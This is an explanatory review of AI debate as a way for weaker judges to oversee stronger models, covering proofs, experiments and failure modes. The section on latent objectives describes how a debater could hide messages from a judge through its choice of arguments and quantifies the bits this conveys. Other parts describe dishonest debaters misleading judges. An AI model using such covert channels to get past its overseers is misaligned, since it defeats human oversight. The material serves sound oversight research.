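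A judge who misjudges 2% of the steps and checks all 100 will see at least one apparent flaw in 87% of the true arguments. The researchers had a similar problem when they wrote out honest arguments about physics. Two of these already had about 30 sub-claims with less than half of the tree complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single sub-claim, which the researchers thought was probably too much to expect of a judge.

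Spot checks work if a false conclusion would need many errors, as in the single-adviser proofs of Chen and colleagues. Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted on arguments that are small enough to search at random, or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the prover splits a claim into smaller ones and the estimator gives the probability that each is true. The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. In a review of a large program, for example, it might not find the bug, but it could see where bugs are likely and assign a low probability that those parts work. The programmer, as prover, would then have to supply tests showing that they do.

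A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers a question with yes or no. The estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability picks yes or no, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. It then splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
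4. A random draw from those probabilities marks each sub-claim as true or false, and a fixed rule works out whether the larger claim would then hold. If this result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses by the same measure.
5. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debate repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that sub-claim.
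6. At the last level, a person judges the chosen claim, and the prover gains or loses according to how the verdict compares with the estimate. A fresh copy of the prover, which hasn't seen the debate, supplies the evidence for this claim, so the prover can't adapt its evidence to the dispute.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Rewards grow by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so an estimator that lies early and contradicts itself later loses more than it gained.

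#### The rewards for true and false arguments

In a hypothetical debate with ρ = 4 and a single split into 100 sub-claims, the opening reward is at most 1/16 (0.0625). The consistency check in step 4 can change the reward by at most ¼, and the human verdict can change it by at most 1.

Suppose the claim is false because one of 100 necessary steps is wrong, and the prover says it is true. The estimator doesn't know which step is wrong. It gives the claim a probability of 0% and says that exactly one step is wrong, with each equally likely, so every step has a 99% chance of being right. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing from the first two rewards. The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The judge finds the step correct 99 times in 100, and each time the prover gains 0.01. Once in 100 it loses 0.99. Its average gain is zero, so lying is unprofitable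 even though the estimator hasn't located the flaw. Admitting that the claim was false would have earned the prover 0.0625.

A dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are right. The prover picks any step, the judge confirms it, and the prover gains only 0.01. An honest estimator would have lost 0.0625, so the estimator does better by doubting this true argument.

If any 60 of the 100 sub-claims are enough to establish the conclusion, the trick fails. To defend its 0%, the estimator has to suppose that at least 41 sub-claims are wrong, so it must give at least one of them a 41% or higher chance of being wrong. The prover picks that one and gains at least 0.41. The estimator could instead admit that the sub-claims are true, but this would contradict its 0% for the whole claim, and it would lose 0.25 in the consistency check.

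| Claim and argument | What the estimator does | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| True | Gives honest estimates | 0.0625 |
| False, with one hidden flaw in 100 necessary steps | Spreads its doubt over the steps | 0 |
| True, with 100 necessary steps | Spreads the same doubt | 0.01 |
| True, with any 60 of 100 steps enough | Spreads doubt over the steps | At least 0.41 |

### Stability and the two guarantees

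The last two rows differ in stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most probability ρ × ε of changing. This must hold for every ε and every way the errors might coincide.

If an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be right, a 1% chance of error in each can make the conclusion fail every time, because the errors may fall so that exactly one step is always wrong. That argument is therefore stable only for a ρ of 100 or more. If the argument needs only 60 of the 100 steps to be right, the chance of error in each step must reach 41% before the conclusion can fail every time, so a ρ of about 2.4 is enough. The stability condition applies to every claim the debate might reach, not only the one at the top.

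Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the protocol, in which d is the number of levels:

- **Completeness** protects true answers. Suppose the prover can correctly answer every sub-claim in its argument, and the argument is ρ-stable. An honest prover then earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the estimator does and however much computing power it has.
- **Soundness** protects against false ones. For every prover there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward to at most the share of questions it answers correctly, multiplied by 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. A prover that is right 70% of the time therefore earns about 70% of what an always honest one would.

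Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so a liar gains nothing by making its argument delicate or hard to search. The protocol rejects some true answers because its completeness does depend on stability. In the invented debate, a true argument with 100 necessary steps earned 0.01 and a false one earned 0, both far below the honest reward. A protocol that accepted the true argument would also have to accept the false one. A prover that knows both a delicate and a sturdy argument for the same conclusion would learn to use the sturdy one. A prover that knows only the delicate argument loses, even if both debaters know that its answer is right.

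Raising ρ to 100 would let the delicate argument through, but training would need more debates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of ρᵈ debates to get a useful signal. With one split (d = 1) and ρ = 100, that is about 100 debates, which is no better than checking steps at random.

#### What the proof leaves to training

The estimator in the soundness proof does only moderately more computation than the prover, but the bound on its work grows eightfold with each extra sub-claim it has to consider at once, so the proof treats the number of sub-claims as small and fixed. The example above uses 100 sub-claims to keep the arithmetic simple, but a debate within these limits would split each claim into a few parts at a time, over many levels.

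Nobody could build the estimator the way the proof does, either, because that requires knowing the truth. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then repeatedly corrects it wherever the prover could tell its estimates from the truth. This shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always trains against an estimator that has adjusted to its current strategy. They also suggest comparing the probabilities that two language models assign to each step of an argument, which would be an easier first experiment than the full protocol.

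### What a correct verdict leaves uncontrolled

These guarantees concern the prover's answer, but the judge may learn other things from a debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes that a debater usually has several ways to win and can choose among them for its own reasons. In Oda's case, the honest debater might prove the fine with the court letter or with a neighbour's speech that calls Tomas a thief. Both quotations are genuine and lead to the right verdict, but the speech also gives the judge a low opinion of Tomas, which is irrelevant to her question.

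The paper distinguishes a debater's task objective, which is to win, from a latent objective, which is anything else it wants the debate to achieve. The concern is that a debater could pursue the latent objective while keeping its chance of winning above some required level. The paper measures one such effect as the amount of information the messages reveal about a matter outside the task, whether or not the judge notices.

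A debater can convey information through its choice among equally good arguments. Choosing one of 16 can convey four bits, and ten such choices can convey 40 bits, enough to single out one item from a trillion. In the paper's analysis of doubly-efficient debate, the information in a slightly biased probability grows with the square of the bias, so a debater that halves the bias can convey the same amount of information by using four times as many rounds.

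The paper partly addresses this by letting the opponent check several rounds together and object if the debater's probabilities keep deviating from human judgement. This leaves less room for small, persistent biases but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't rule out other hidden messages. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also say their protocol doesn't yet deal with information that debaters hide in sub-claims, or with systematic errors in human judgement.

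### Can such schemes work?

Debate's usefulness depends largely on how many important questions have stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when an argument rests on fuzzy human judgements, since a conclusion that depends on the exact values of many rough estimates deserves suspicion anyway. Medical evidence is often stable, because a few flawed trials rarely overturn the balance of all the others. Mathematical proofs aren't, since one false step ruins them, but a program can check them mechanically. The researchers call it optimistic to hope that every relevant problem has either a stable argument or one that a program can check.

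A rocket launch seems to allow neither a sturdy argument nor a proof by program that it is safe, because it can fail if any one of many parts fails, and no program can prove that a weld will hold. Engineers add spare parts partly to make such arguments sturdier, but they can't duplicate everything. Cases like this support the more pessimistic view of Barnes and Christiano. They also doubt that debate can verify knowledge that a model picked up from patterns in data instead of step-by-step reasoning, and for that knowledge they suggest studying when a model's generalisations deserve trust.

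Researchers also disagree about whether the larger goal that debate is meant to serve can be achieved. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, debated Irving for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky said he expects superalignment, the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond what current human institutions, or any close to them, can achieve. Irving signaled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

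Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions, so a better theorem wouldn't refute it. Developers would still have to adopt the protocol, meet its conditions and notice when an argument doesn't meet them. The theorem does weaken one reason for pessimism, the idea that a debate can penalise a flawed argument only if the opponent can find the flaw.

In a June 2026 interview with Reed, Irving said he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, so his disagreement doesn't rest on confidence that today's methods will keep working. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, works on theory partly because experiments with current models can only approach superintelligence from below. Theory might show in advance that a particular obstacle defeats one family of methods but not another.

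## Debate without a hidden text: code, mathematics and science questions

When an AI system writes a program or solves a physics problem, the judge usually has all the same information, but can't solve the problem or check the solution without help. The debaters have no passage to quote, so she can't rely on what they tell her unless she can check it in some other way. In debates about hidden stories, a model judge did worst when the debaters could argue but not quote, which is a reason to doubt that truth keeps its advantage on code, mathematics and science questions.

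### What a judge can check for herself

A judge can check some claims by working them through. Suppose a ferry makes seven trips a day with 12 passengers on each, a ticket costs $3, and the day's fuel costs $40. Two debaters defend different programs for calculating the owner's daily profit. The correct program adds up the fares and then subtracts the fuel, which gives $212. The wrong one subtracts the fuel after every trip, which gives a loss of $28. A judge who wouldn't have noticed the mistake can confirm it once the honest debater points to the faulty line, because the $40 in the question is the fuel cost for the whole day.

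For one task, Kenton and colleagues took school mathematics problems, had a model write several programs for each, and paired a program that gets the right answer with one that doesn't. In another task, which tests logic, the question lists rules, such as that every cat is a carnivore, and each debater defends a chain of reasoning from them. The judge sees all the rules and can check every step against them.

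In a dispute about a longer program, a debater can name an input on which the program fails. The judge can then run the program on that input or trace it by hand. This check takes moments, even if finding the input took a long search.

This kind of evidence favours the debater who says that a program is wrong, because one failing input is enough to prove it and no single input can prove the opposite. Like the debater who says that Tomas never learns about the boat, a debater defending a correct program can only challenge the opponent to produce evidence against the claim. Debates about programs should therefore be better at exposing wrong answers than at confirming right ones.

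Factual claims are the hardest for the judge to check. If the debaters disagree about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, she can compare what they say with what she remembers and look for contradictions. She will not detect a false account that is consistent with itself and with her memory.

### A truth advantage without a gain

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on five text-only tasks without an article: the mathematics and logic tasks, GPQA's hard science questions without the expert's explanation, general school and college questions, and questions that tempt people and models to repeat common falsehoods. Debate beat consultancy on these tasks, but it compared much less favourably with the judge alone.

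| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

On a sixth task, college questions about images, only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge, and debate again made no clear difference (p = 0.11). The researchers put the most weight on the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as judges, where debate gave little or no gain over the judge alone. They think Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and that a judge as strong as the debaters doesn't represent the situation debate is meant for.

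Debate lowered Gemini Pro 1.5's accuracy as a judge on the tasks without an article, but the true answer was still easier to defend. In a separate set of one-round debates with the same judge, Kenton and colleagues gave each of five debaters of different strength one rating for the true side and another for the false side. All five did better on the true side, and the advantage was especially clear on those tasks.

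Both results can hold because the judge already knows a lot. In the invented example, a debate lowered a judge's accuracy from 80% to 70%, but the true side still won well over half the time. Between equal debaters, debate changes the truth advantage by twice the gain, so a negative gain removes part of the advantage that comes from the judge's own knowledge.

#### Judges who miss a flaw that the debater found

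To see how debate goes wrong, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged incorrectly. Twelve came from the logic task, where the judge could check everything. In 11 of those, the judge made a logical mistake, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument.

The other 12 came from the questions about common falsehoods, where the causes were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. In two more, the honest debater argued badly, and in one, the judge reasoned badly. Only one required verified information from outside the debate to settle.

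So a judge can have all the information she needs and still get the answer wrong. Asking her to reason step by step before answering tended to lower accuracy or make no difference. The researchers suspect that weak judges relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

When Gemini Pro 1.5 could pick its own side, it chose the right answer to 84% of the text-only questions. As on the hidden-article tasks, weaker judges were then more accurate with a lone consultant than with a debate, but they noticed the consultant's mistakes much less often.

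### A critic for programs and puzzles

Elasky and colleagues dropped the assigned sides. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its own answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, reads the answer and says whether it agrees. Both then argue for two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. In the consultancy used for comparison, the judge hears only the proposer. Since no model has to defend a false answer on purpose, the study measures how much a critic helps the judge but can't measure the truth advantage.

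The problems were 976 programming contest questions and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a grid is correct if it matches the solution exactly.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. The F1 score for a verdict such as "correct" combines how often that verdict is right with the share of correct answers that receive it. Macro-F1 averages this with the same score for "incorrect". If 74 of 100 answers are correct, a judge that approves everything has an accuracy of 74% but a macro-F1 of only 0.43. The table gives the difference between debate and consultancy in points, which are hundredths of macro-F1.

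| Debaters | Judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programs | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programs | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

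Debate clearly helped three of the five judges. The other two results are compatible with no effect, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to three to five points. The first gain depends on the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the judge did better in consultancy than before, and debate's lead shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

For the three judges that gained, debate lowered the rate of approving wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points compared with consultancy, and hardly changed how often they rejected right ones. This would make sense if it is easier to show an input on which a program fails than to show that the program is correct. Approving fewer wrong answers also matters for training, since rewarding a wrong answer teaches a model to repeat the mistake.

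A critic's approval can also help a judge. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the answers to puzzles that it could rarely solve itself, it tended to doubt the correct ones. With the critic's opinion added, it accepted 33 percentage points more of the correct answers and about 9 points more of the wrong ones.

#### The first message did most of the work

On the first pair in the table, the judge's macro-F1 was 0.66 when it saw only the problem and the answer. It was 0.69 when the judge also saw the proposer's defence, 0.85 when it saw a single message from the critic instead, and 0.83 after a full debate. For all three judges that improved, the verdicts after the critic's first message matched those after the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

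The rebuttals probably added little because the critic's first message could already contain what the judge needed, such as a failing input. In the theoretical debates, each round narrows the dispute towards one checkable step, but a failing input is already such a step, so later rounds have nothing left to narrow. Elasky and colleagues limit the finding to judging finished answers and leave open whether rebuttals help in training.

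The extra computing doesn't explain the gain either. When two independent consultants each defended their own answers to the programming questions, the first judge's score rose by only 2 points, which could be due to chance, and the weakest judge's score fell by nearly 6.

#### Checking a critique or reporting it

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge checks what the critic says.

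In every pair, including the two without a gain, the critic was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that alone isn't enough. In those two pairs, the critic was about as good at checking as the judge. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse, and the critic for Qwen3-4B was less than one point better.

The second condition depends on what the judge does with a critique. Suppose the critic says that a program crashes when its input is an empty list. One judge works through the program with an empty list and finds that it crashes. Another writes that the critic has raised concerns about unusual inputs, but that the proposer disputes them and seems more convincing. The second judge has treated the critique as testimony instead of checking it, and has learned only that the debaters disagree.

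The researchers reviewed samples of the judges' explanations and counted how often a correct verdict rested on the judge's own check. For the three judges that gained, this share was 88% to 100% in both consultancy and debate. For the gpt-oss judge, it was 82% in consultancy but only 31% in debate, and for Qwen3-4B it was 67% in consultancy and 53% in debate.

These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. If a critic knows no more than the judge, the judge can gain little from it, even by checking carefully. Testing the second condition would require pairing a good critic with a judge that doesn't check, which none of the five pairs did.

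A judge can also make mistakes when it checks an answer itself. In some debates, the first Qwen judge rejected a correct answer that both the proposer and the critic had defended. It often invented a test input, made an arithmetic mistake while tracing the program on it, and concluded that the program failed. It had instructions to distrust the proposer and to work through an example. Removing these and similar instructions raised its score in consultancy by 8 points and changed its score in debate by about 1. A judge that could run the program would avoid these tracing mistakes.

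Even the successful judges scored within three points of the critic, so they learned little beyond what it knew. The critic also had no incentive to lie. It mostly erred by approving wrong answers, but a critic rewarded for winning might invent flaws, and the judge would then have to do much more to tell real flaws from invented ones.

### Science claims that the judge cannot look up

Carro and colleagues tested the harder case, in which the judge mostly has to weigh facts rather than calculate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement in every pair. In one pair, the true statement says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one says that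 the country funded research into such flights and gave up when they proved unworkable. The researchers took the true statements from reliable sources, but no experts reviewed the pairs.

Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Their instructions gave them no documents, search tool or quotation check. They could mention names and dates from memory, or invent them, and the researchers told the human judges not to look anything up. In the published debate about supersonic flight, the honest debater says that the airliner Concorde entered service in 1976 and that a federal ban kept it from flying across America. The dishonest debater replies that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this, but other judges have to decide which account sounds right.

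The study also restricted the dishonest debater by requiring each side to argue from a general claim. The dishonest side therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed. This rule kept the two sides from drifting towards the same position, but a dishonest debater allowed to admit that Concorde flew could have made a subtler argument.

#### Why people started below half

The study involved 507 people across five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 of them. They chose between the two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

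Of the 92 people, 38 (41.3%) picked the true statement. Guessing would be right half the time, so something misled them. Before seeing the two statements, each person said which of two general claims they believed, for instance that supersonic aircraft exist or that they don't. The researchers kept the groups who believed the true and false claims roughly equal in size, and they had written each false statement to fit the false claim. Of the 45 people who started with the false belief, 9 (20%) picked the true statement, compared with 29 of the other 47 (62%).

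After the debate, 53 of the 92 people were right. The debate had corrected 19 people and misled 4. This is a substantial gain, but the truth advantage with equally skilled debaters was 15 points, far below the 76 points in the hidden-story debates with human judges. With a sample of 92 people, the true accuracy after a debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 68%.

In two other experiments in the same study, 232 participants also read a debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. Their accuracy started at about 50% and rose by 11 points in one experiment and 4 in the other, though neither rise was statistically clear. Across all three groups (324 people), accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, a gain of 10 points and a truth advantage of 17. The first group probably started low partly by chance, which would make its 16-point gain somewhat too high an estimate of the effect.

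The 80 people who tried consultancy became no more accurate, going from 51% to 49%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. In debate, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68.

#### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also had eight AI models judge the debates. The table shows the results when the models had no special instructions about what to believe. The last column follows from the accuracy after the debate, because two copies of the same model argued in each debate.

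| Judge | Before | After | Gain | Truth advantage after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (first group of 92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | 15 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | 81 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | 92 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | 83 points |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −1.5 | 70 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | 58 points |
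| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | −9.6 | 17 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | −11.6 | 26 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | −5 points |

Only the changes for the human judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically clear. The human judges gained the most from debate. GPT-4o gained nothing, although the honest debater had a far easier time with it as judge than with the humans. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so the honest side won easily and debate had little to add, while the human judges knew less and had more to learn.

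The three small models lost accuracy partly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side's argument came first and 42% when it came second. The researchers showed every debate in both orders. Using only one order could have made the same debates look very helpful or very harmful.

They also told some models to hold the false general belief, to imitate the mistaken people. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% in this condition but lowered GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions asked the models both to speak from the assigned belief and to give it up if the arguments were strong enough. A model that kept the false belief may just have been following the instruction to speak from it.

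### Does debate help most at an intermediate gap?

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat weaker than the debaters. The results of Kenton and colleagues fit this, because debate hurt both the weakest judge and the judge that matched the debaters, and any gains were among the judges in between. In the newer study, the small models and Claude Sonnet 4 all lost accuracy. Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit from its arguments.

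Other results fit less well. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 both started at about 85%, so they were about equally far behind the debaters on these questions, yet one lost six points and the other gained six. People presumably had the widest gap and gained the most. Carro and colleagues call their proposal tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

Across the five pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the gap, measured as the difference between how many problems the debater and the judge can solve alone, doesn't predict how much debate helps. The widest gap was 50 percentage points, for the Gemini models on the puzzles, and debate helped a lot there. But the first Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair both had gaps of about 9 points, and debate helped one judge by 14 points of macro-F1 and the other by 1. This is a rough test because it compares pairs across two kinds of task.

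Elasky and colleagues reused the transcripts from the first Qwen pair but replaced the judge with the same model that had played the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the judge's score after consultancy rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while its score after debate stayed at about 0.84. Debate still helped this judge slightly, whereas it had hurt the equal-strength judge that Kenton and colleagues tested. One possible reason is that the second debater in Kenton's study always had to oppose the first, while the critic in Elasky's study could agree with a correct answer.

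An intermediate peak would appear if a stronger judge had less to learn from the debaters but was better at using what they told her. In an invented example, the critic is right 85% of the time. The judge matches that accuracy when she can follow and check the critic's argument, and otherwise she keeps her own answer.

| Judge's accuracy alone | How often she can use the critic's argument | Accuracy after the debate | Gain |
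|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 58% | 3 points |
| 65% | 50% | 75% | 10 points |
| 75% | 80% | 83% | 8 points |
| 85% | 100% | 85% | 0 points |

The peak depends on knowledge and the ability to check arguments rising together, and they don't have to. An adult who has never read about exoplanets knows less about them than a small language model does, but can follow a 100-word argument and is less easily swayed by its position on the page. That would explain why people gained despite a wide gap. A single number for the gap therefore isn't enough to predict whether a judge will benefit, and knowledge and the ability to check need to be measured separately.

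The evidence is thinnest for judges far weaker than the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for. Elasky and colleagues also tried to change the judge in their weakest pair, but the replacement model kept repeating itself, and they considered the scores too noisy to report.

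## Evidence from the open web, where sources may be wrong

A court letter in Oda's story is real within that story, so a debater who quotes it can mislead the judge only about what it means. On the open web, a program can confirm that a page contains a quoted sentence, but the sentence may be false, and on most disputed questions both debaters can find a real page that supports them. A dishonest debater can quote an accurate page selectively, as it can with a story, or, more simply, quote an inaccurate page in full.

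### From the claim to the source

Suppose two debaters argue about whether marrowleaf, a fictional herbal tea, lowers blood pressure. It doesn't. The dishonest debater quotes the website of a natural medicine institute, whose staff write that patients' blood pressure fell after a month on the tea. The honest debater quotes a medical review that found no difference between the tea and a placebo. The program finds both quotes on the cited pages and marks them as verified.

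So far the judge knows only that the two pages disagree, so the debaters begin to argue about the pages instead of the tea. The honest debater says that the institute belongs to a company that sells the tea, and that its study had no comparison group. The dishonest debater replies that a drug company paid for the review. Each of these claims needs a page to support it, and the opponent can question that page too. The exchange ends only when it reaches something the judge can check or already trusts, such as the company's entry in a public register, the trial data, or an institution that both sides accepted before the debate began. The 2018 proposal relies on disputes narrowing to a step that the judge can check, but on the open web such a step may not exist.

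When both debaters can cite a page, the outcome depends on how well the judge can tell which is more reliable. Suppose the honest debater always finds a supporting page, and the dishonest one finds a less reliable page with probability f. If only the honest debater has a page, the judge picks that side. If both do, she picks the more reliable page with probability r. She is right with probability (1 − f) + f × r.

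| Chance that a page supports the false answer (f) | Judge can only guess which page is reliable (r = 50%) | r = 70% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| 95% | 52.5% | 71.5% | 90.5% |

The quotation check stops debaters from inventing pages, so it is the judge's main protection against false answers when few of them have a real page behind them. When nearly all of them do, her accuracy depends almost entirely on how well she compares sources, which the check doesn't improve.

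### Debates about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debates of this kind in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had labelled true or false by checking journal articles. One claim is that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. GPT-4o played both debaters and, in the comparison condition, the consultant.

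The judges were 68 people in the United States. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. Each judge gave an answer, questioned the AI over three rounds and answered again. The researchers collected 448 sessions of debate and 448 of consultancy.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Debate's lead |
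|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. Its lead over consultancy was much larger among mainstream judges only because consultancy made them worse and made sceptics slightly better. The lead among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

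The truth advantage after debate was 40 points, though the judges' first answers already favoured the truth by 26 points. In consultancy, the published counts imply that judges sided with the consultant in 84% of sessions where it argued for the true answer and 63% of those where it argued for the false one, a truth advantage of 21 points.

Debate also made the judges' confidence more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges' scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 in debate but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 in consultancy. After consultancy, judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

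Some of debate's lead over consultancy may come from how the judges were chosen. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. These judges were also more practised by then. Their first answers were only two points more accurate, so they didn't know much more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

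#### What counted as evidence

For each claim, the researchers ran a Google search, kept the top 15 results and had GPT-4o expand the short extracts into longer texts. The debaters received a pool of both factual pages and misinformation. They could cite any of it, tagging the key evidence and giving the page's address beside it. The judges had no access to the pages.

Some of the model judges were told to count evidence as verified if it had a tag and a web address, and no program compared the tagged words with the page. This is a much weaker rule than the exact-match check in the hidden-story debates. The debaters worked from texts that GPT-4o had expanded, so a point they cited might not have been on the page, although the researchers say they took care to keep the texts accurate.

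The study doesn't isolate the effect of these rules, because it had no condition in which debaters argued without sources and none in which judges could open the pages. The gain may not have required sources, since people's accuracy also rose in the science debates of Carro and colleagues, where debaters had no source text.

The pool may also have favoured the honest side. The researchers found factual pages easily, but to find misinformation they often had to search unreliable sites or look further down the results. A judge who recognised a health agency's web address but not the other side's could have used that as a clue. This imbalance is realistic for COVID-19, on which public agencies have published a great deal. The clue would help less on questions where the false answer appears on respectable sites.

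#### Model judges with and without a persona

The researchers also used AI models as judges. They gave some of the models a persona, a description of one of the human participants that included age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters know | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters don't know | 77.3% |
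| Qwen2.5-7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |

Personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by eight or nine points but didn't make it judge debates more like the people it imitated. It reached the same verdict as the human judge in 66% of debates with a persona and 68% without one.

The gain may come partly from stricter attention to evidence, because the published instructions for judges with personas include a section on evidence that the plain judges' instructions lack. The section defines what counts as verified and tells judges to challenge claims without a proper citation. The experiment can't separate the effect of this section from the effect of the persona.

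Only models judged the climate claims. Debate again gave steadier results than consultancy, where accuracy fell sharply when the consultant argued for the false answer. But accuracy on this set is hard to interpret, because 146 of the 184 claims were true and a judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 79% of the time.

### What the word "verified" does to a model

It is easy to mistake a mark showing that a quotation appears on the page for a sign that the quotation is true. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) measured how strongly eight models respond to such a label by asking them trivia questions, then repeating the questions with a short note in which a "verified source" endorsed a wrong answer. The note overturned 45% to 88% of the initially correct answers in seven of the models, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted it.

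In the five open-weight models, the same wrong answer changed the fewest answers when it was worded as a hedged suggestion and the most when it was attributed to a verified source. A plain factual note in the same format changed at most 2.9%. In most models, the verified source also changed more answers than a user who claimed to be an expert. Kumar and Chopra suggest that training against flattery has taught models to resist users but not sources.

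This matters for debate because designers want judges to rely on the marks. Khan and colleagues had to rewrite their instructions before model judges gave verified quotations more weight than unverified ones. Giving them more weight is right when the source is a story, but a judge that did the same with web pages could accept a false sentence because a program had found it there. A label such as "found on this page" might do less damage than "verified", though nobody has tested this in a debate. Unlike the trivia experiment, a debate has an opponent who can argue against the note.

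Besides a note's wording, the quality of the false evidence itself affects how much damage it does. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave models false passages about general knowledge, everyday ethics and ambiguous pronouns. Here "verified" means that two model judges had confirmed a passage was suitably misleading. On the two tasks with only two possible answers, verified passages did three to seven times as much damage as the others. The models answering the questions never saw the judges' verdict, so the difference reflects how well the passages were written rather than the effect of a label.

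The models discussed each question as a group, without assigned sides, and then voted or let the last speaker decide. When every member had read a false passage, the group scored 16 to 45 points below a single model that had read none. On the pronoun questions, groups of five got 75–87% right when no member was misinformed and 37–58% right when all five were.

After discussion in groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed members who began with a wrong answer ended with the right one. Groups with few misinformed members did well mainly because the others outvoted them. A two-sided debate has no majority to outvote a misinformed debater. If both debaters' searches return the same false page and neither finds a better one, nobody has evidence to challenge it.

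### Fact-checking systems with two sides

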